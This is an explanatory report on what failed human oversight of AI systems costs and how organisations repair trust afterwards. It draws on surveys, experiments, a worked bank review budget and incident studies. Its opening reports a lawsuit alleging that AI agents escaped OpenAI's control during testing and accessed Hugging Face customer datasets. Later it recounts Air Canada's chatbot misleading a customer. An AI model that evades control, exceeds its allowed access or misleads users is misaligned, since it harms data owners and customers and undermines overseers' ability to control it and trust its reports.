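A California lawsuit may eventually put a price on inadequate oversight of AI agents. On 16 November 2026, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The complaint accuses the company of developing and testing its models "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public" (AFP, *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026).

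Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs and misled the public. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), one allegation is that the company told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit singles out OpenAI over a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified. Pusateri also pointed to the company's published reports and stronger safeguards, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the claims.

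The state wants the court to order changes, make OpenAI give up profits from the alleged violations, and penalize each of two defendants $2,500 per violation. The total penalty would depend heavily on what counts as one violation. Counting 80 incidents against both defendants would bring it to $400,000, while counting a misleading statement once for each of a million users would bring it to $5 billion. Neither figure would measure the harm to Hugging Face, which says the agents accessed five customer datasets.

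### Company surveys of AI losses

In an anonymous online survey, the consulting and accounting firm EY (2025) asked 975 senior executives about their companies' losses from AI-related risks. The executives all had some responsibility for AI, and their companies had annual revenue above $1 billion and were spread across 21 countries. In *How can responsible AI bridge the gap between investment and impact?*, EY reports that 99 per cent of the companies had lost money from these risks and 64 per cent had lost more than $1 million. It estimates the average loss at $4.4 million and the combined loss at $4.3 billion.

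For a company with $1 billion in annual sales, $4.4 million is 0.44 per cent of sales, and the share is smaller for larger companies. The executives reported the figures themselves, and there is little sign in the survey that anyone checked them against accounts. On a related question, only 12 per cent of the executives could match five AI risks to the right controls.

EY does not separate human from technical causes. The most common problems were breaking AI regulations (57 per cent), setbacks to sustainability goals (55 per cent) and biased outputs (53 per cent). A biased output could come from the data, the model or a manager who released the model despite its test results. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Firms Lose Average of £2.9m to AI Risk* lists poor training data and high energy use among the leading problems at the 100 British firms in the survey. Poor training data is a cause of failure,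 but high energy use may be an ordinary running cost of a system that works properly.

The survey's closest measure of human failure is its comparison of companies' controls. Companies that had lost more than $10 million had an average of 4.5 of ten recommended controls in place, compared with 6.4 for those that had lost $1 million or less. Missing controls may have caused some of the losses, but companies in riskier businesses could also have lost more regardless of their controls. EY has an interest in the first explanation because it sells advice on AI and risk management.

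IBM's annual report separates human from technical causes, but it covers data breaches rather than failures to oversee AI. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, studied 602 organisations breached between March 2025 and February 2026, and IBM (2026) sponsored and analysed the research. The average breach cost $4.99 million. Malicious attacks accounted for 55 per cent of breaches, human error for 23 per cent and IT failures for 22 per cent (Underhill, 2026, *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*). The previous year's shares were 51, 26 and 23 per cent (CyberScoop, 2025).

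These are breaches of any kind of data, and most have nothing to do with a reviewer missing an AI system's error. The percentages are shares of breaches, not of costs, so multiplying $4.99 million by 23 per cent would not give the cost of human error. The 23 per cent also leaves out some breaches that people contributed to. For example, a fake email sent to an employee counts as a malicious attack, but it works only if the employee falls for it.

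About one in five organisations in IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reported a breach of an AI model or application. IBM traces many of these breaches to weaknesses around the model, such as badly configured cloud services, which are often human failures. Of the affected organisations, 92 per cent lacked proper controls on who could use their AI. Most of the others lacked them too, since only 40 per cent of all organisations in the report used access controls on AI models and data, but the higher share among breached organisations still suggests that the controls help.

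IBM sells security products and advertises some of them beside these findings. Security teams quietly use IBM's report to justify their next budget, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). Neither company's commercial interest makes its figures wrong. But every organisation in IBM's sample had already had a breach, so the average cost doesn't measure how likely a breach is, and a bank can't use either survey to work out what its own reviewers' mistakes cost.

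### A budget for better review

A deployer can use its own figures to estimate what better review is worth. Suppose a bank's software makes a million decisions a year and is wrong in 1 per cent of them, and each error that reviewers miss costs $500. If reviewers catch 60 per cent of the 10,000 errors, they miss 4,000, which cost $2.0 million. If they catch 90 per cent, they miss 1,000, which cost $0.5 million. Better review therefore saves $1.5 million a year. If it costs an extra $1 per decision, or $1 million in all, the net gain is $0.5 million.

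In general, the gain per decision is p × d × L − k, where p is the software's error rate, d the improvement in the detection rate, L the cost of a missed error and k the extra cost of review. Here that is 0.01 × 0.3 × $500 − $1, or 50 cents. The answer changes quickly when errors are cheaper or rarer:

| Software's error rate | Cost of a missed error | Saving from better review | Net gain after $1 million of extra review |
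|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $500 | $1.5 million | $0.5 million |
| 1% | $200 | $0.6 million | −$0.4 million |
| 0.5% | $500 | $0.75 million | −$0.25 million |
| 0.1% | $500 | $0.15 million | −$0.85 million |
| 0.1% | $12,000 | $3.6 million | $2.6 million |

At a 1 per cent error rate, better review pays for itself only if a missed error costs more than about $333. If a missed error costs $500, the error rate has to be above about 0.67 per cent for better review to pay for itself. Rare errors can still justify careful review if they are expensive enough, as in the last row.

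The result depends heavily on the detection rate, which the bank can estimate only roughly from a test with a few dozen seeded errors. If better review raises detection to 80 per cent instead of 90, the saving falls to $1 million and the net gain disappears. False alarms also reduce the gain. The software makes 990,000 correct decisions, and if more suspicious reviewers overturn one in a thousand of those, they create 990 new errors. At $500 each, these cost $495,000 and cancel almost the whole gain.

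The bank could gain more by giving the better review only to the riskiest fifth of the files, which would cost an extra $200,000. If these files contain four-fifths of the errors, the better review would catch 2,400 more errors, worth $1.2 million, and the net gain would double to $1 million.

An average of $500 also leaves out the chance that thousands of errors share a cause and force the bank to reopen old decisions, as the Dutch government had to. If there is a 1 per cent chance each year of a $50 million repair programme, and better review halves that chance, the gain rises by $250,000 a year. The bank can only guess at this probability, but leaving it out treats it as zero.

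The bank itself may lose money on better review, because it does not bear the whole cost of an error. If applicants bear $450 of every $500, catching 3,000 more errors saves the bank only $150,000. Better review that costs $1 million would leave the bank $850,000 worse off, even though the bank and its applicants together would be $500,000 better off. Requiring the bank to compensate applicants would remove that conflict, but only if they find out about the errors and claim.

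## How oversight failures erode trust and how trust is repaired

When applicants learn that the bank wrongly refused them, the bank may lose their trust in addition to paying them compensation. Suppose the bank promised every refused applicant a human review, and a newspaper reveals that many of the reviews took nine seconds. Customers may doubt the bank's other promises. Loan reviewers may doubt the software, and the lending department may doubt the risk staff who approved it.

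### Trust and justified reliance

The newspaper story could damage the public's trust in an organisation, users' trust in a tool, and teams' trust in one another. A failure can damage one and leave the others intact. The AI company Seekr reports on its blog that people surveyed trusted AI systems about 20 points more than the companies that build them. Someone with those views might keep using a chatbot but disbelieve its maker's account of an accident.

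People also base their trust on different evidence. Vereschak, Alizadeh and colleagues distinguish the people behind an AI system from the people it helps make decisions about. A loan reviewer sees hundreds of recommendations a week, but an applicant sees one letter and has to judge the software mainly by what the bank says about it.

Trust is the expectation that someone or something will do what you depend on it to do. Reliance means acting on that expectation, and it is justified if it matches how well the person or system performs. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) calls a mismatch in either direction "trust miscalibration". Losing trust in an unreliable system therefore improves calibration.

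Suppose an appeal would cost a refused applicant $40 worth of her time, and winning it would be worth $600 to her. If she believes that one refusal in 100 is wrong, and that an appeal would correct it, appealing is worth $6 on average, so she doesn't bother. If the newspaper shows that one in ten is wrong, appealing is worth $60, so she appeals. The bank's original failure harmed her, but learning about it leaves her better off, even though she now trusts the bank less.

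### How failed oversight lowers trust

In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* uses the example of a hospital with a system called DocBot to explain why the EU AI Act treats oversight as a source of trust. When staff catch flawed outputs, the risk to patients falls, which gives patients and managers a reason to trust the system. But announcing human oversight raises trust without lowering the risk if staff don't catch the flaws.

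The technology website CNET assured readers that a human editor fact-checked its AI-written articles before publication, but it eventually corrected more than half of them, according to *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026). An error in one of these articles shows that the editor failed as well as the writer, which gives readers a reason to doubt every other article that editors were said to have checked.

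Concealment and delay do a different kind of damage because they make outsiders doubt information they cannot check. If a company reports 20 incidents and a journalist finds another, outsiders can no longer assume the company's count is complete.

Blaming a junior person can weaken trust inside an organisation. Popchanovska and colleagues describe a Utah law firm that dismissed the law clerk who had prepared a court filing with case citations invented by ChatGPT. The clerk may well have been at fault, and the court also sanctioned the attorney. But when the most junior person involved loses their job, colleagues may decide it is safer to hide their own mistakes. The effect is probably worse if that person is a "moral crumple zone", someone blamed for a failure they had little control over.

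People may also stop listening to warnings. Ahmed and colleagues describe alert fatigue in hospitals, where too many redundant warnings make staff less responsive to the critical ones. The people who give warnings could also become less willing to give them. For example, testers whose doubts did not stop OpenAI's GPT-4o update have less reason to speak up next time.

Distrust between teams also creates extra work. If the bank's lending department no longer believes the risk staff's test results, it may repeat the tests. Rereading 200 files at four minutes each takes more than 13 hours, which is worthwhile only if the original tests were poor.

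### What people do after seeing an algorithm err

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports the best-known experiments on lost trust in a tool. In three of its five studies, participants acted as business school admissions officers and predicted what percentile of their class real students had reached. In the other two, they predicted how US states ranked by number of departing airline passengers. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same data. Participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or a person's, which in most of the studies meant their own.

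Participants differed in whether they had seen the model's accuracy, the person's accuracy, both, or neither before choosing. The table gives average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, in the first student study (361 people) and the larger airline study (1,036 people).

| What participants had seen | Students: confidence in model | Students: confidence in self | Airlines: confidence in model | Airlines: confidence in self |
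|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3.04 | 2.70 | 3.75 | 2.92 |
| Own results | 3.17 | 2.47 | 3.61 | 2.78 |
| Model's results | 2.49 | 2.60 | 3.34 | 2.83 |
| Both | 2.63 | 2.66 | 3.36 | 2.90 |

Seeing the model's results lowered people's confidence in it, but seeing their own results barely changed their confidence in themselves. In all four studies that varied participants' experience, those who had seen the model perform were also less likely to bet on it. Yet the model forecast better throughout. People made 15 to 29 per cent more error than the model when predicting students' success, and 90 to 97 per cent more in the airline task. Of the 741 participants who saw both sets of results, 610 saw the model do better. Even they tended to avoid it, though in the smaller airline study the effect among them could have been due to chance (p = 0.11).

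Some of the lost confidence may have been reasonable, because participants in the first student study could not have known beforehand that the model missed a student's true position by about 23 percentile points on average. But their own forecasts missed by about 27 points, so abandoning the model made their results worse. Choosing the model would have earned them $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for choosing their own forecasts.

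*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) later narrowed the finding by reporting that people prefer algorithmic to human judgement. This fits the first row of the table, where people who had seen no results had more confidence in the model than in themselves. People don't seem to start with a general dislike of algorithms, so a deployer may have a lot of trust to lose.

How obvious a mistake is also affects trust. *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, by Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman, reports four experiments on errors that even people with limited expertise confidently recognise. Participants avoided an algorithm more after such errors than after equally large ones that were harder to spot. Two of the experiments also tested reactions to another person, and participants avoided someone who made a blatant mistake in much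 the same way. Much of what looks like hostility to machines may therefore be a general reaction to obvious incompetence.

For the bank, this means that the errors that harm customers most do not always damage their trust most. An applicant whose refusal letter says she has no income, when she has a payslip from last week, knows that the bank is wrong. Another applicant may lose just as much because of a badly chosen threshold and never suspect an error. A bank that cared only about its reputation would tell reviewers to look for errors that applicants can easily spot.

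Earlier trust can influence how people react to a failure. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), people worked with a robot that failed in several ways, such as freezing or gripping badly. Their trust ratings depended on how much they had trusted the robot before the failure, but the number of failures made no detectable difference (p = 0.72). This finding may not apply to repeated failures by a bank, because a robot that freezes in an experiment does the participant little harm.

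### Blaming a person or an algorithm

In most real incidents, people learn about the failure and its supposed cause together, so it is hard to tell which of them changed their trust. A few experiments vary only the cause. *When Algorithms Fail* (Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi, 2021) found that consumers forgave a brand more readily for an algorithm's error than for a person's. They saw the algorithm as having less of a mind, and so as less responsible. They were less forgiving if the algorithm had human characteristics, used machine learning, or did a subjective or interactive task. A bank whose software uses machine learning could therefore expect less leniency than a company whose spreadsheet had gone wrong.

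The McCombs School of Business' *Sorry, Siri* reports that participants in another experiment from the same research preferred technological to human supervision as a way of preventing further errors. The American Marketing Association's *When Algorithms Go Bad* (2021) says managers can often reduce the backlash by stressing the algorithm's role, and should not publicise human supervision after a crisis, even though such supervision may be effective.

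This advice is for protecting a brand, and following it could mislead people. If a reviewer confirmed the wrongful refusal in nine seconds, blaming only the software leaves out the human review, the part of the process that most needs repair. It also gives journalists a second story if they later learn about the reviewer.

In *Person-Thing Orientation and Brand-Crisis*, Malika and Maheswaran used a similar comparison. Their 470 participants read a press release about a car recall that blamed the defect on either an engineer or a computer algorithm. They argue that people's reactions depend partly on whether they are more oriented towards people or things. These experiments compare human error with algorithm error, and there seems to be little or no work that adds faulty data as a third explanation. There also appear to be no experiments in which a company promises human review and people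 then learn that the review was perfunctory.

There is more evidence about public trust before an oversight failure than after one. An online experiment by Naomi Aoki, listed by the University of Tokyo, suggests that assuring people that humans are still in the decision loop is important for public trust. If that assurance creates trust, an organisation has a reason to give it even if its reviewers catch no errors.

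Mentioning AI can lower trust in a professional. *Public Reactions to AI Use by Physicians* surveyed 1,276 US adults in January 2025, showing each of them one of four versions of an advertisement for a family doctor. On a five-point scale, their willingness to book an appointment averaged 3.61 if the advertisement did not mention AI, 3.32 if it said the doctor used AI for administration, 3.16 for diagnosis and 3.15 for treatment, according to Patient Care Online's *Study Sheds Light on Public Perception of Physicians Who Use AI*. The researchers call the effects relatively small. A summary from the University of Würzburg raises the concern that doctors might trust AI blindly, which has more to do with oversight than with the software.

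Colleagues react similarly. Medical Economics (2025) reports a randomised experiment with 276 clinicians, who gave lower marks for clinical skill and competence to doctors who appeared to rely on generative AI. The marks fell most when the AI seemed to make the decision, and less when the doctor used it only to verify one. Little of the evidence here concerns trust between co-workers, and this experiment involved no failure. But it suggests one reason staff might hide their use of AI, which would prevent others from checking it.

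Visible disagreement between a doctor and an AI system may also reduce trust. MDLinx's *AI disagreement may shake patients' trust in doctors* (2026) describes an experiment in which a chatbot either agreed or disagreed with "Dr. Alex", an AI-powered doctor. Disagreement made participants perceive more medical uncertainty and think the doctor was lazier, but only if they perceived the doctor as relatively human-like. If patients react to human doctors in the same way, a doctor who rightly overrules an AI system could lose their trust.

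### What organisations do after an incident

Popchanovska and colleagues collected 9,705 entries from three databases of AI incidents, each represented by one news article. A language model extracted what people and organisations had reportedly done in response, then classified 6,893 of the entries. One entry could have up to five labels. The ranges show how the shares differed between databases:

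| Reported response | Share of classified entries |
|---|---|
| Legal or regulatory action, including lawsuits | 34–45% |
| Investigation of the incident | 30–43% |
| Restricting or withdrawing the system | 20–25% |
| Compensation, or limits on selling the system | 13–16% |
| Training, extra staff or support for those affected | 11–17% |
| Denial or avoidance | 3–4% |

The figures make organisations look more responsive than they probably are. They leave out 2,803 entries (29 per cent) in which the model found no response or no AI incident. They count announced plans as well as completed ones, and include action by courts and regulators. They probably undercount denial, because articles rarely report that a company stayed silent. But they also miss repairs that companies make privately.

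*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) applied a much stricter test to 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database, counting only proactive public acknowledgements by the organisation responsible. The database's editors had begun tagging official responses from developers and deployers in 2023, and had tagged 163 reports about 48 incidents. Only five of those reports met the test. The others mostly recorded what victims, legislators or other people did, or quoted a company's answer to a journalist. Untagged incidents may have had responses too, so the count is better evidence of how rarely companies volunteer an account than of how often they respond at all.

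Richards and colleagues examined five official responses to AI incidents and found that they expressed an intention to learn but did not say what the company had learned or what it would do differently. One response concerned Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its launch. Another was a report on a security robot that had collided with a 16-month-old boy. In a third, Google admitted that its Gemini chatbot had produced inaccurate historical images.

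Companies that did answer questions often pointed to someone else. The publisher of Sports Illustrated, accused of running AI-generated articles under fake authors' names, said a supplier had assured it that humans wrote and edited them. The developer of an algorithm for predicting sepsis, which made far more errors in a hospital than advertised, said customers could tailor the model to their practice. Both statements may be true, but they show only that each company expected someone else to do the checking.

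Companies were no more likely to respond when they were easy to identify. Cases where one organisation had both developed and deployed the system made up 45 per cent of all incidents but only 33 per cent of those with a tagged response. Outside pressure seemed to matter more. Richards and colleagues found that large technology companies engaged more seriously when a regulator had jurisdiction. Microsoft responded to the Tay incident with a blog post, but when it had harmed an organisation, it opened an official investigation within a month. These comparisons involve only a handful of cases, and the researchers treat them as tentative.

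### Disclosure, explanation, compensation and change

Crisis-communication theory, as Popchanovska and colleagues summarise it, sorts public responses to a crisis into denying responsibility, diminishing it with excuses, and rebuilding through apology and compensation. The right response depends on how responsible people think the organisation is. An organisation that promised human review will usually look responsible when the review fails, so it has little to gain from denial or excuses. Rebuilding trust on a sound basis takes disclosure, an explanation, compensation and a change that outsiders can check. The evidence for all four is limited, and neither study of incident responses tested whether any response worked.

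Disclosure comes first because people cannot appeal a decision or claim compensation for an error they haven't heard about. The bank could write to everyone it refused after a recent job change, say how many cases it will reopen, and admit what it doesn't yet know. The evidence for disclosure comes from cases, such as Cruise's lost permits and Meta's hurried removal of its chatbot rules after a reporter asked about them, which show that concealment can harm a company but not how these companies would have fared if they had been open. Disclosure may well lower trust at first, and it should if people had trusted the bank too much.

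The evidence for explanation is better, though it concerns people's willingness to take advice rather than their reaction to a broken promise. Across seven preregistered studies, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found that people avoid algorithmic advice because they assume, often wrongly, that algorithms cannot learn from mistakes. Highlighting an algorithm's ability to learn reduced this avoidance. The bank could claim that its software learns only if that were true, and software that stays the same until the next release does not learn from complaints. The bank would instead have to explain who will correct the software and when.

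Many explanations come with an apology. *AI Apology* (2024) reviews research on systems that apologise for themselves, and is mainly relevant to trust in a tool. A chatbot's apology requires nothing of its owner and commits nobody to act. The head of lending controls the reviewers' quota, so an apology from that person can at least include a promise they are able to keep.

Compensation repairs some of the harm, but the trust an organisation loses by fighting over it may outweigh the money it saves. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after travelling, which was against the airline's policy. The airline admitted that the chatbot had misled him but refused the refund, arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$812. Nobody measured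 the dispute's effect on customers' trust, but few people would feel safer using a chatbot after the company running it had denied responsibility for it. Compensation that arrives years late, as it did for many parents in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, is also unlikely to restore much confidence.

The last step is a change that people outside the organisation can verify. One option is to give users some control. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found in three studies that people choosing between their own forecasts and an imperfect algorithm's would use the algorithm if they could modify it even slightly. This might help win back the bank's reviewers, but it is less relevant to loan applicants, who don't operate the software. *The Impact of Direct and Third-Party Control* separates a user's own control from approval by a human supervisor, and applicants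 usually get only the supervisor. Letting people make small adjustments may also increase their use of a system without making it more accurate.

A promise that no one can verify is worth little. CNET told staff in January that it would stop using AI to generate articles, but by February it was reportedly preparing to start again. In 2023, after a breach exposed ChatGPT users' conversations and payment information, Italy's data protection authority restricted the processing of Italians' data and gave OpenAI 20 days to report what it had done in response. OpenAI blocked access in Italy, remedied several of the violations and then resumed the service while the authority continued to investigate. Although the case did not involve a failed reviewer, Italian users had more than OpenAI's word that something had changed.

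The bank could offer similar assurance by letting an independent auditor plant errors among its files and publish how many the reviewers catch. Suppose they caught 45 of 60 before the scandal and catch 54 of 60 afterwards, on errors of the same kind and difficulty. If the reviewers had not improved, a difference that large would arise by chance only about 3 per cent of the time, so customers would have fairly good reason to trust the reviews more than before. If the reviewers still caught only 45, the bank should publish that too, and refused applicants would have good reason to appeal.
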